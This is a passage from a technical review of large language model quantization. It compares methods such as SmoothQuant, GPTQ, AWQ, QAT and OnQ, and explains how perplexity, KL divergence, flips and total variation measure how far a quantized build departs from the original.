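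The software estimates the largest activations from calibration text (512 sentences in the original tests) and usually builds the division into the preceding layer, so the division adds no time when the model runs. An α of 0.5 suited most of the models Xiao and colleagues tried, but GLM-130B, which has more outliers, needed 0.75.

SmoothQuant makes the weights harder to round. The added error can be tolerable at 8 bits, but may not be at fewer. Gong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.14 for the original Llama-3-8B. With SmoothQuant, it was 7.04 with 6-bit weights and activations, and 8.85 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Rotation methods such as QuaRot instead mix the channels together, which spreads the outliers across them. QuaRot's perplexity was 6.95 with 6-bit weights and activations, but 40.81 with 3-bit weights and 16-bit activations, where AWQ's was 8.57. Rotation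 removed more of the outliers, but it doesn't account for the error in the layer's output.

### llama.cpp and the importance matrix

The k-quant formats in llama.cpp, such as Q4_K, specify how a file stores its integers and scales, but not how the converter chooses them. *Llamas on the Web* (2026), a paper on running quantized models in a browser, reports that the reasoning behind the k-quant design was never fully explained, although llama.cpp has since borrowed techniques from GPTQ and AWQ.

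The converter can optionally use an importance matrix, or imatrix. To make one, a separate tool runs a text file through the 16-bit model and adds up the squared activations for each input of each layer. The converter uses these sums to weight the rounding errors when it chooses a block's scale, so the scale fits most closely where the inputs are large. In GPTQ's terms, the sums are the diagonal of *H* (apart from the factor of 2). They measure how large each input is, but not which inputs rise and fall together, so the converter can't adjust one weight to offset another's error.

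llama.cpp's documentation advises against using the matrix for the output head, and the tool leaves that layer out by default. The command for a Q4_K_M build is otherwise the same with or without a matrix, and so is the resulting format. Two files named Q4_K_M can therefore have the same size and different integers, depending on whether the uploader used a matrix and which text went into it.

### What calibration data leaves out

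GPTQ depends more on its calibration text than AWQ does, because it uses the relationships between inputs as well as their sizes. Lin and colleagues calibrated 3-bit builds of OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested them on both. When the calibration and test texts were of different kinds, perplexity rose by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. Lin and colleagues developed AWQ, but independent tests also found GPTQ more sensitive. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the words of the calibration text for a 3-bit Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose by 0.57 with GPTQ and 0.16 with AWQ. Hu and Ramachandran repeated their 4-bit conversions with three random samples from the same source, and scores varied by 4 to 24% with GPTQ and by at most 2% with AWQ.

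All these methods are designed to keep each layer's numerical output close to the original's on the sample text. They don't account for kinds of text missing from the sample, such as another language or a different style of request, and they don't test what the complete model writes. A small numerical change in one layer may leave every answer intact or reverse a close decision, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

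The choice of calibration text matters for safety because a model refuses mainly when someone asks for something harmful, and general web text contains few such exchanges. Frantar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the effects of compression on bias deserved a thorough study, since they had tested only standard accuracy measures. Using different calibration text or adding a safety term to the objective can change the outcome.

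### Dividing precision among layers

A converter can also give different layers different formats. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with about 550 billion weights, is a detailed example from June 2026. Some of its layers use attention, and others use Mamba, an alternative that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text. NVIDIA lists the precision of each part of its NVFP4 checkpoint:

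| Part of the model | Stored format |
|---|---|
| Routed experts (each token uses a few) | NVFP4 |
| Shared experts (every token uses them) | FP8 |
| Main Mamba weights | FP8 |
| Attention weights | BF16 |
| Input embeddings and output head | BF16 |
| Extra layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 |
| KV cache | FP8 |

The conversion reduced the model from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB, an average of 5.03 bits per weight. For the average to be that low, the routed experts must hold between 85 and 95% of the weights. The other parts can stay at higher precision because converting the whole model to NVFP4 would have saved only about 37 GB more.

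NVIDIA's Model Optimizer software can automatically choose a format for each layer. The user sets an average bit width, such as 4.8 bits, and lists the allowed formats. The software estimates how sensitive each layer is to rounding, then searches for the best assignment of formats that stays within that average.

The choice of scales also made a difference at a fixed 5.03 bits. The standard method maps the largest weight in a block to 6, the largest value in the 4-bit format. The format has no value between 4 and 6, so weights that map to that range can have large rounding errors. For a block of weights 10, 20, 30 and 40, the ideal scale would be 6.67, and the nearest available one is 6.5. Dividing the weight 30 by 6.5 gives 4.62, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 26, an error of 13%. With a scale of 10, the largest weight maps to 4 and all four weights are exact. NVIDIA's "four-over-six"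 method quantizes each block both ways and keeps the version with the smaller error.

Relative to the BF16 original, the median score across benchmarks was 96.8% with the standard scales and 98.5% with four-over-six. A third method, which searched more widely for the scale with the lowest squared error, reached 98.4%. It cut the error in the weights by a further 27.1% compared with four-over-six but brought no consistent benefit on the benchmarks, so smaller rounding errors evidently don't guarantee a better model.

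NVIDIA had compared similar options on an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, where GPTQ did best of the four methods on two benchmarks and worst on a third. All four quantized versions beat the original on one of these benchmarks, a test of reasoning over long texts, so part of the variation is probably noise.

Blackwell chips run the NVFP4 parts of the Nemotron 3 Ultra file as W4A4, but on Hopper chips the serving software switches to W4A16. A test on one kind of chip therefore doesn't fully cover the other.

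### Where an extra bit does most good

Hu and Ramachandran found that finer scales throughout a model can be a better use of the same memory than more precision for sensitive layers. They started from 4-bit models with one scale per row and compared two ways to use another 0.146 bits per weight. The first used a scale for every 128 weights throughout the model. The second raised some layers to 8 bits, choosing those that improved the model most when raised individually.

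On all eight models, finer scales recovered more of the accuracy lost between 8 and 4 bits than repairing selected layers did, by 21 to 52 percentage points. On Llama-3-8B, finer scales recovered 79% of the loss and layer repair recovered 45%. On Qwen3-1.7B, they recovered 67% and 15%, respectively. The comparison favored layer repair, though, because Hu and Ramachandran chose which layers to repair using the same questions they used for scoring.

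The repair did poorly because the damage was spread across many layers. Recovering three quarters of the loss required restoring about half the layers on average. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring the best three layers recovered nearly all of the loss, but 0.146 bits is enough to restore only about 1.3 layers. Neither the size of the rounding errors nor where the model did most of its computing reliably predicted which layers to restore.

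The finer scales raised the average score by 0.095, far more than the choice of method did. GPTQ added a further 0.020 and AWQ 0.017. The GPTQ and AWQ figures exclude Qwen3-8B, where the GPTQ build scored implausibly higher than the original.

These results aren't evidence against NVIDIA's mixed checkpoint. NVFP4 and llama.cpp's k-quants already use blocks far smaller than 128 weights, so most current builds already have this easy improvement. Hu and Ramachandran didn't test whether the damage is equally spread out in builds that start from finer scales, or in models above 8 billion weights. For a custom build, it makes sense to try smaller blocks before protecting individual layers.

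### Training with the rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding. The software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight but computes the model's outputs with the rounded version. It applies the training corrections to the high-precision copy, where small corrections can add up until the weight rounds to a different value. After training, the developer rounds the weights one last time and publishes the result. The method needs training data and far more computing than GPTQ or AWQ, so the model's developer usually does it.

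Google used quantization-aware training (QAT) for Gemma 3 in 2025. Willison (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, lists the 27-billion-weight model at 14.1 GB, down from 54 GB, or about 4.2 bits per weight. In June 2026 Google released similar checkpoints for Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a version trained for llama.cpp's Q4_0 format and a mobile version of the two smallest models. The mobile version stores some parts at 2 bits and fixes the activation scales during training, so a phone doesn't have to compute them for every token.

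Google reports that the extra training gives Gemma 4 higher overall quality than standard post-training quantization does. This is Google's own assessment, so it needs checking on the deployer's tasks. The benefit is specific to the format used in training. Converting the checkpoint to a different 4-bit format introduces rounding errors that the training didn't cover. Google also publishes unquantized copies of the trained weights. These are a useful reference for the final rounding step, but they differ from the original Gemma 4 weights because of the extra training.

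A common form of this training makes the quantized model imitate the original's next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, argue that this works badly for long reasoning. In use, the quantized model continues its own text, which drifts further from the training texts as an answer grows. In a 2-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, repeated tokens made up 6.7% of about the first 4,000 tokens of its answers and 21.1% of the text beyond about 8,000.

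The OnQ method starts from a quantized model that has already had some calibration. This model generates answers to prompts in mathematics, code, science and general instructions. The 16-bit original then computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in each answer, including after the quantized model's mistakes. Training moves the quantized model's probabilities toward the original's, correcting both those that are too low and those that are too high. Answers are short for the first 100 steps, while the quantized model's repetition fades, and longer after that.

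Zheng and colleagues averaged the scores on nine benchmarks. GPTQ and AutoRound are post-training methods, and the other three involve training:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, 3-bit | Qwen3-8B, 3-bit | Qwen3-8B, 2-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 67.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| GPTQ | 16.1 | 76.4 | 2.9 |
| AutoRound | 52.0 | 74.3 | 33.9 |
| BitDistiller | 47.4 | 77.4 | 60.4 |
| ReasoningQAT | 57.4 | 77.8 | 60.2 |
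| OnQ | 60.8 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

The choice of method changes the 2-bit score by nearly 68 points. Even with OnQ, 2 bits isn't a safe choice for hard problems. The 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 71.9% to 44.1% on recent questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. A 3-bit OnQ build of Qwen3-4B uses about a quarter fewer bits for its quantized weights than the 2-bit build of the 8-billion-weight model, yet it averaged higher on the nine benchmarks, at 76.3. The tests didn't include 4-bit builds or safety behavior, and the training prompts covered much the same subjects as the benchmarks.

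### Models released at about 4 bits

Some models have no 16-bit original. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with the expert weights already in MXFP4 and didn't publish a 16-bit version. A 16-bit copy made from the released file takes up more space but contains the same 4-bit values, so it can't serve as an unquantized reference.

A deployer can't measure how much the rounding degraded these models, because the public has no unrounded version to compare them with. Any safety or ability tests that OpenAI ran on the released model already include the effect of 4-bit weights. Converting the model again, for instance from MXFP4 to a llama.cpp format, rounds the weights a second time on a different grid, so a deployer should compare the new build with OpenAI's file.

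## Measuring how far a quantized model departs from the original

A deployer can judge a quantized build by how well it does a task, measured by perplexity and accuracy, or by how closely it reproduces the original, measured by KL divergence, top-token agreement and flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) argues for reporting both, because most deployers want a drop-in replacement and not a different model that happens to score the same.

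### Perplexity

Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

and lower is better. Suppose the original gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or 3.16. A build that gives the same tokens 0.25, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 also has a perplexity of 3.16, although every probability has doubled or halved.

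Dutta and colleagues tried to show this cancellation by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. But the demonstration overstates the problem. Perplexity stayed constant only because the noisy probabilities no longer summed to 1. A real model rescales its probabilities so that they do, and noise that strong would then have raised perplexity enormously.

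The choice of text is a bigger limitation. By convention, llama.cpp's contributors measure perplexity on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Like general calibration text, these articles contain few refusals, so a quantized model could stop refusing without its perplexity changing.

### KL divergence and top-token agreement

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that don't occur in the text. If the original gives token *v* probability *p*(*v*) and the quantized build gives it *q*(*v*), then at each position

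KL = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) ÷ *q*(*v*))

summed over the vocabulary. The usual figure is the average over all positions in a text. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first.

Take two positions and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Position | Original | Quantized | KL divergence | Top token |
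|---|---|---|---:|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.0053 | changes |
| Second | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.0367 | stays the same |

The average KL divergence is 0.021 and top-token agreement is 50%. The quantized model would produce a different word only at the first position, although the divergence at the second is seven times as large.

For quantized models close to the original, KL divergence is much less noisy than perplexity. In the measurements of Llama 3 8B on llama.cpp's *Perplexity* page, quantizing to Q8_0 raised perplexity by 0.0027 with an uncertainty of 0.0010, while KL divergence was 0.001355 with an uncertainty of 0.000006.

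The best-known table of KL divergence against bits per weight is old and comes from one individual. Artefact2 (2024), in *GGUF quantizations overview*, measured llama.cpp builds of Mistral-7B in February 2024:

| Build | Bits per weight | Median KL | KL exceeded at 1% of positions | Top tokens that differ | Change in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q6_K | 6.57 | 0.0032 | 0.022 | 3.9% | −0.1% |
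| Q5_K_M | 5.67 | 0.0043 | 0.037 | 4.4% | +0.05% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.83 | 0.0075 | 0.089 | 5.8% | +0.6% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.89 | 0.0171 | 0.255 | 8.4% | +2.6% |
| Q2_K | 3.00 | 0.0588 | 1.034 | 14.9% | +12% |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.20 | 0.1751 | 2.498 | 23.1% | +35% |
| IQ1_S | 1.78 | 0.5495 | 5.517 | 38.4% | +152% |

Median divergence barely rises down to almost 5 bits, then climbs steeply below 3. Going from 6.57 to 4.83 bits adds 0.004, while going from 3.00 to 2.20 adds 0.116. Perplexity at Q6_K is slightly better than the original's, even though one top token in 26 has changed. The importance matrices came from the training part of the same Wikipedia collection, so these builds probably do better here than they would on other kinds of text. Most other sources report the mean, which a few positions with very high divergence pull up, so their figures aren't comparable with these medians.

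Top-token agreement also needs careful interpretation, because in these tests both models read the same text at every position, while in use one different token can change everything after it. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a 5.70-bit build of Qwen3-8B with the original on 15 prompts and found a median agreement of 98.2%. If disagreements were independent, only 16% of 100-token answers would match word for word. Disagreements tend to cluster, so the real share is higher. Many of the differences will be harmless changes of wording.

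### Accuracy and flips

Accuracy is the share of test items a model answers correctly. A flip is an item on which the quantized build's answer changes between right and wrong relative to the original's. Suppose both models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Quantized build right | Quantized build wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |

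The accuracy difference is gains minus losses, divided by the number of items, so here it is (4 − 4) ÷ 100 = 0. The flip rate uses their sum instead, so it is (4 + 4) ÷ 100 = 8%.

Someone who asks new questions every day wouldn't notice the change, because the quantized model is wrong as often as the original. But a company that had checked the original's answers to a fixed set of questions would find that the quantized model gets four wrong that the original got right. If those four all concerned one subject, users asking about it would get worse answers while other users got better ones. If the questions were instead harmful requests that the model should refuse, the quantized model would comply with four that the original refused, even though both models refuse 80% of the requests.

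Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models in July 2024. They tested chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's in most cases. These are their results for two Llama 2 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Conversion | 7B: accuracy change, points | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change, points | 70B: flips |
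|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights only | +0.08 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | −2.36 | 13.6% | −0.24 | 3.7% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.58 | 8.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.62 | 7.5% | −0.76 | 4.1% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.7% | −0.78 | 5.7% |

Dutta and colleagues summarize the 4-bit results for the 70-billion-weight model as flips in 3 to 8% of answers. Their tables give 1.7 to 5.8% for the chat version across the seven sets, and up to 7.9% on MMLU for the version without chat training. On the 70B model, the two 8-bit methods that also round the activations flipped nearly as many answers as 4-bit GPTQ, while rounding only the weights to 8 bits flipped almost none.

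Gains and losses nearly balance, even though the model has more right answers to lose and more ways to be wrong. This is because its margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, tends to be smaller when it is wrong. On MMLU, the 70B model's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so rounding overturned wrong answers more easily. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed. By the paper's counts, about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the one in three expected by chance with three options left.

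The flip rate does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would raise the 4-bit bitsandbytes figure for the 70B model from 5.7% to 8.1%.

Answers flip more often on tasks that require long responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 4-bit build of Llama-2-70B-chat scored 44.2% against the original's 43.3%, yet 18.3% of its answers had flipped. Dutta and colleagues also argue that builds with more flips write worse, but their evidence is weak. GPT-4 scored the 70B model's conversations at 7.43 out of 10 before quantization and 6.80 to 7.02 at 4 bits. However, the 8-bit GPTQ build scored only 7.23 despite having hardly any flips, and two quantized builds of the 13B model scored about 0.3 higher than their original.

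### From KL divergence to changed tokens

KL divergence has no obvious unit, so it's hard to tell whether 0.03 is a lot. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the share of top tokens that change grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence. (Felicio calls these changes flips as well, but they are changes of token, whether right or wrong.)

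Suppose rounding shifts the scores that the model gives to tokens by a small amount ε. A top token changes only where its lead over the runner-up is smaller than the shift, and the share of positions with so small a lead grows in proportion to ε. KL divergence grows with ε², because it's zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero in either direction. With two equally likely tokens, raising one score by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.0050, four times as much. Therefore

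share of top tokens changed ≈ *c* × √KL

where *c* depends on the model and the text. Halving the divergence removes only about 29% of the changed tokens. Felicio checked this on Gemma 3 checkpoints made with quantization-aware training. Their KL divergence was 29 to 57% of that of ordinary 4-bit versions, but they still had 55 to 77% as many changed tokens.

The data cover 802 altered copies of 19 open models, from 1 to 72 billion weights, on five collections of text. The alterations included rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, a quantized KV cache, pruning (setting weights to zero) and random noise. For any one model and text, nine kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve. llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3 8B allow an independent check:

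| Build | Mean KL | Top tokens that differ | *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 0.0014 | 2.3% | 0.63 |
| Q6_K | 0.0055 | 4.0% | 0.54 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0313 | 8.1% | 0.46 |
| Q2_K | 0.4451 | 28.9% | 0.43 |

The rule is a fair approximation. If it held exactly, *c* would be the same in every row, but *c* falls by about a third while the divergence grows more than 300-fold. Felicio also found slightly slower growth than a square root on ordinary text. The Q8_0 row is the least reliable because llama.cpp rounds the original model's scores when it saves them, which alone adds a divergence of about 0.0006.

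The rule works best for divergences between 0.001 and 0.25. Above 0.25, it increasingly underestimates the changes, and it fails completely for plain 2-bit rounding, which changed 94 to 100% of top tokens.

The square-root relationship also can't be used to apply a figure from one text to another, because *c* ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. This variation comes mostly from how the divergence is spread across tokens. Suppose two texts both have an average divergence of 0.01. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in 16 has a divergence of 0.16 and the rest have none, the average square root is 0.025, so only about a quarter as many tokens change. Mathematical solutions are closer to the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain. Felicio registered five predictions about Python code before generating the data.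 The square-root growth held for all eight models tested, but three predictions about KL divergence, including that all methods share one curve, each failed for at least half of the models.

The fifth prediction, which held for all eight, concerned total variation, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which uses it to judge quantized models, describes it as the smallest share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the three-token example, it is 0.05 at the first position and 0.10 at the second. Felicio found that average total variation nearly equals the share of changed top tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. When two builds came from different models and texts, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for total variation.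 For builds of one model on one text, KL divergence gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) attributes KL divergence's popularity largely to the convenience of per-token values that add up to the value for a whole text.

### Whether the changes are for the worse

None of these distances shows whether a change is harmful. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that each had a KL divergence of about 0.10 from the original and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 points on GSM8K and the other gained 4.8.

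Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested the same point on 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They write a build's score as

original's score + flips × (2*f* − 1) ÷ items

where *f* is the share of flips that are improvements. In the 100-question example *f* is one half, so the score doesn't move. Across all builds, higher KL divergence went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the 17 Qwen builds closest to the original the correlation was zero, and among the 16 closest Devstral builds it was a weak −0.24. KL divergence still tracked how many answers flipped, but not reliably in which direction.

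The result is weaker than it looks because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation below it was not significant. Scores among these builds also differ so little that noise could hide a real trend. Several of the researchers work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized builds and had at least one in the test. Still, KL divergence seems useful for ruling out a badly damaged build, but not for choosing between two good ones.

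An average can also hide a rare but serious change. The first few tokens of a reply often determine whether a model refuses, but a divergence of 1 at one of those tokens adds only 0.0001 to the mean over a 10,000-token text.

### Agreement on correct answers

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose another measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of items that both models answer correctly. It is 76% in the 100-question example. When both models score 80%, it can range from 60% to 80%, so the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 40% even though accuracy is equal.

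One study tested llama.cpp builds of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The highest agreement with the original model was 68.2%, for Mistral-7B at Q6_K, which the study reports as a flip rate of 31.8%. But agreement here includes only questions both models answered correctly, so the 31.8% also counts questions both got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the build 71.0%, so the flip rate, meaning the share of questions only one of them got right, was 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%.

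Even 15.4% is probably too high. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.1% before quantization, 64.2% at Q8_0 and 64.5% at Q4_K. Its perplexity on Wikitext-2 rose from 6.45 to 8.12 at Q8_0, whereas llama.cpp measured a rise of 0.04% for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Rounding to 8 bits doesn't do that much damage, so it is more likely that Rababah and colleagues scored the originals and the quantized versions with different software or settings. These numbers therefore don't show how much quantization changes a model. The measure itself is useful, but both models have to go through exactly the same test.

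### When software gets KL divergence wrong

KL divergence can't be negative, but software sometimes returns negative values. Yang, Tang and colleagues traced the problem in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (November 2026). The sum contains positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, such as 0.0527 and −0.0474 at the first position in the three-token example. The closer the two models are, the more completely the terms cancel, until the rounding errors are as large as the result and can make it negative.

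Yang and colleagues tested 8-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 16-bit arithmetic. For a GPTQ build, PyTorch's standard function understated the mean divergence by 19.0% and returned negative values for 30.2% of tokens. For a build made by plain rounding, the figures were 4.4% and 12.3%. With another setting, the function returned a mean of exactly zero. Replacing negative values with zero, the usual advice, hides them but leaves the other errors. Correcting the function isn't enough, because the 16-bit probabilities it receives have already lost the necessary digits. The remedy is to compute the divergence directly from the model's scores, before the software turns them into rounded probabilities.

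llama.cpp's published figures contain negative values too. In its comparison of BF16 and FP16 versions of Llama 3 8B, at least a tenth of the tokens have a divergence below zero. The errors matter little for a 3-bit build, whose divergence is far larger, but they can reverse a ranking of 8-bit builds. Small differences may be meaningless even when the software is correct: *SHq* (2026) disregards gaps of less than about 3% between single builds, because GPTQ can produce different weights on different types of GPU.

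## How much ability is lost at 8, 4 and fewer bits

A well-made 8-bit build usually scores about the same as the 16-bit original, and a 4-bit build loses perhaps a point or two on standard benchmarks. Below about 3 bits per weight, the loss grows quickly. Losses tend to be larger for small models and on tasks that need long reasoning.

### 8 and 4 bits on standard benchmarks

Kurtić and colleagues also ran over 500,000 accuracy evaluations on the three Llama 3.1 models they timed. In the table below, FP8 and INT8 are the floating-point and integer versions of W8A8, and INT4 is W4A16. The researchers quantized the FP8 models by plain rounding and the INT8 and INT4 models with GPTQ.

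The "standard" column averages seven scores on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The "harder" column covers expert knowledge, advanced mathematics, multi-step reasoning and instruction following, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

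| Model | Precision | Standard | Harder | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | 16-bit | 74.1 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | FP8 | 73.6 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | INT8 | 74.3 | 28.0 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| | INT4 | 73.1 | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| 70B | 16-bit | 84.4 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| | FP8 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| | INT8 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| | INT4 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
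| 405B | 16-bit | 86.8 | 48.7 | 86.8 | – |
| | FP8 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 87.0 | – |
| | INT8 | 86.2 | 47.9 | 86.9 | – |
| | INT4 | 86.8 | 48.2 | 85.1 | – |

The FP8 scores are never more than about half a point below the original model's, and Kurtić and colleagues call the format effectively lossless. They put the INT8 loss at 1 to 3% per task, although the 8B model's average scores rose slightly, presumably from noise. INT4 did about as well as INT8 with half as many bits per weight. Its worst result was 96.1% of the original's score, from the 8B model on the harder tests.

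An earlier study found a 10-point loss on the harder tests for an INT8 build of the 405B model. Kurtić and colleagues used better conversion settings and kept the loss below one point at the same precision. So a poor score at 8 bits may well result from how the model was converted.

### One 2026 model from 16 bits to 1

The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and, unlike many newer models, don't produce long reasoning before they answer. In August 2026, Migdał tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, using Unsloth's llama.cpp builds and about $3,000 of rented GPU time.

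Migdał tested the builds on three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 multi-step tasks on the command line. Migdał ran the first two at low, medium and very high reasoning effort, and Terminal-Bench at very high effort with a three-hour limit. Every build used a 16-bit KV cache.

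Migdał plots the scores as charts and describes the differences in words:

| Build | File size | Bits per weight, from the file size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 29 GB | 8.5 | little difference | no change | not run |
| Q4_K_M | 17 GB | 5.0 | little difference | no change | matches the original |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | a bit lower | no change | noticeably lower |

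The smallest build, UD-IQ1_S, is 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight. At that level the model scored around chance (25%) on GPQA Diamond, and longer reasoning made it worse. Migdał calls even the best 1-bit build useless for these benchmarks. The "2-bit" build actually averages about 3.1 bits per weight, so the collapse could begin anywhere between 3.1 and 1.8 bits.

This is one person's test, and Migdał doesn't state how many times each build ran. The 16-bit results reproduced Qwen's published scores on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, so the set-up was probably sound. But with only 89 tasks, a build that solves 70% of them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 79%, so a "match" could hide a loss of several points. Migdał reasonably considers such intervals too wide for comparing builds on identical tasks, but only repeated runs would show how much one build's score varies. Nobody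 can now repeat most of the test exactly, because Unsloth replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files on August 19.

Changing the reasoning effort greatly changed the GPQA Diamond score, while quantizing from 16 bits to Q4_K_M hardly changed it. Two builds therefore need to be compared at the same effort setting.

Two publishers of quantized builds report even better results for the same model. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* reports 91.41% on GPQA Diamond for a 3-bit build and 89.90% for the original. The difference is three questions in a single run, and FriendliAI warns against reading much into it. Both versions scored 100% on a 2025 mathematics competition, so that test can't distinguish between them.

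*Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* describes a build with 2.469 bits per weight as "not measurably worse" than an FP8 version, with one fewer correct answer on GPQA Diamond. But its weights take up 10.15 GB, or about 3.0 bits for each of 27 billion weights. The 2.469 figure evidently leaves out parts stored at higher precision, such as the 8-bit output head. These are the makers' own figures, but they fit Migdał's finding that a model can still work fairly well at around 3 bits.

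Quantization may harm factual knowledge sooner than problem solving, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem in several ways but can recall an obscure date only if its weights store it. Migdał makes this argument in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, using 1,400 factual questions to test the older Qwen3.6-27B. The model kept most of its knowledge in files down to about 16 GB, or 4.7 bits per weight. Below that, it lost knowledge slowly at first and then rapidly.

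### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so rounding has more chances to cause a mistake. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Most were "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The tests covered mathematics, science and programming, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

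With the best conversion methods, 8-bit weights and activations preserved accuracy, and 4-bit weights lowered it by around one point. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the average over five benchmarks dropped from 48.7 by 1.36 points at 4 bits, and to 32.1 with 3-bit AWQ. Accuracy fell most on hard problems, with losses on AIME competition mathematics up to four times those on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Distilled models also lost less accuracy from rounding than QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, where training rewards correct answers.

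Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, looked at the length of the answers as well. With 4-bit weights, both accuracy and length stayed close to the original's. More aggressive rounding made the models less accurate and more long-winded. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-weight distilled model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems; the last column divides the average length by the accuracy:

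| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,200 | 6,100 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 | 9,500 |
| FlatQuant, W4A4KV4 | 66.4% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 | 49,800 |

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu and colleagues also found that models, especially small ones, write longer answers at very low precision. The abstract states that quantized models don't write longer answers, but this applies only to models with minor losses.

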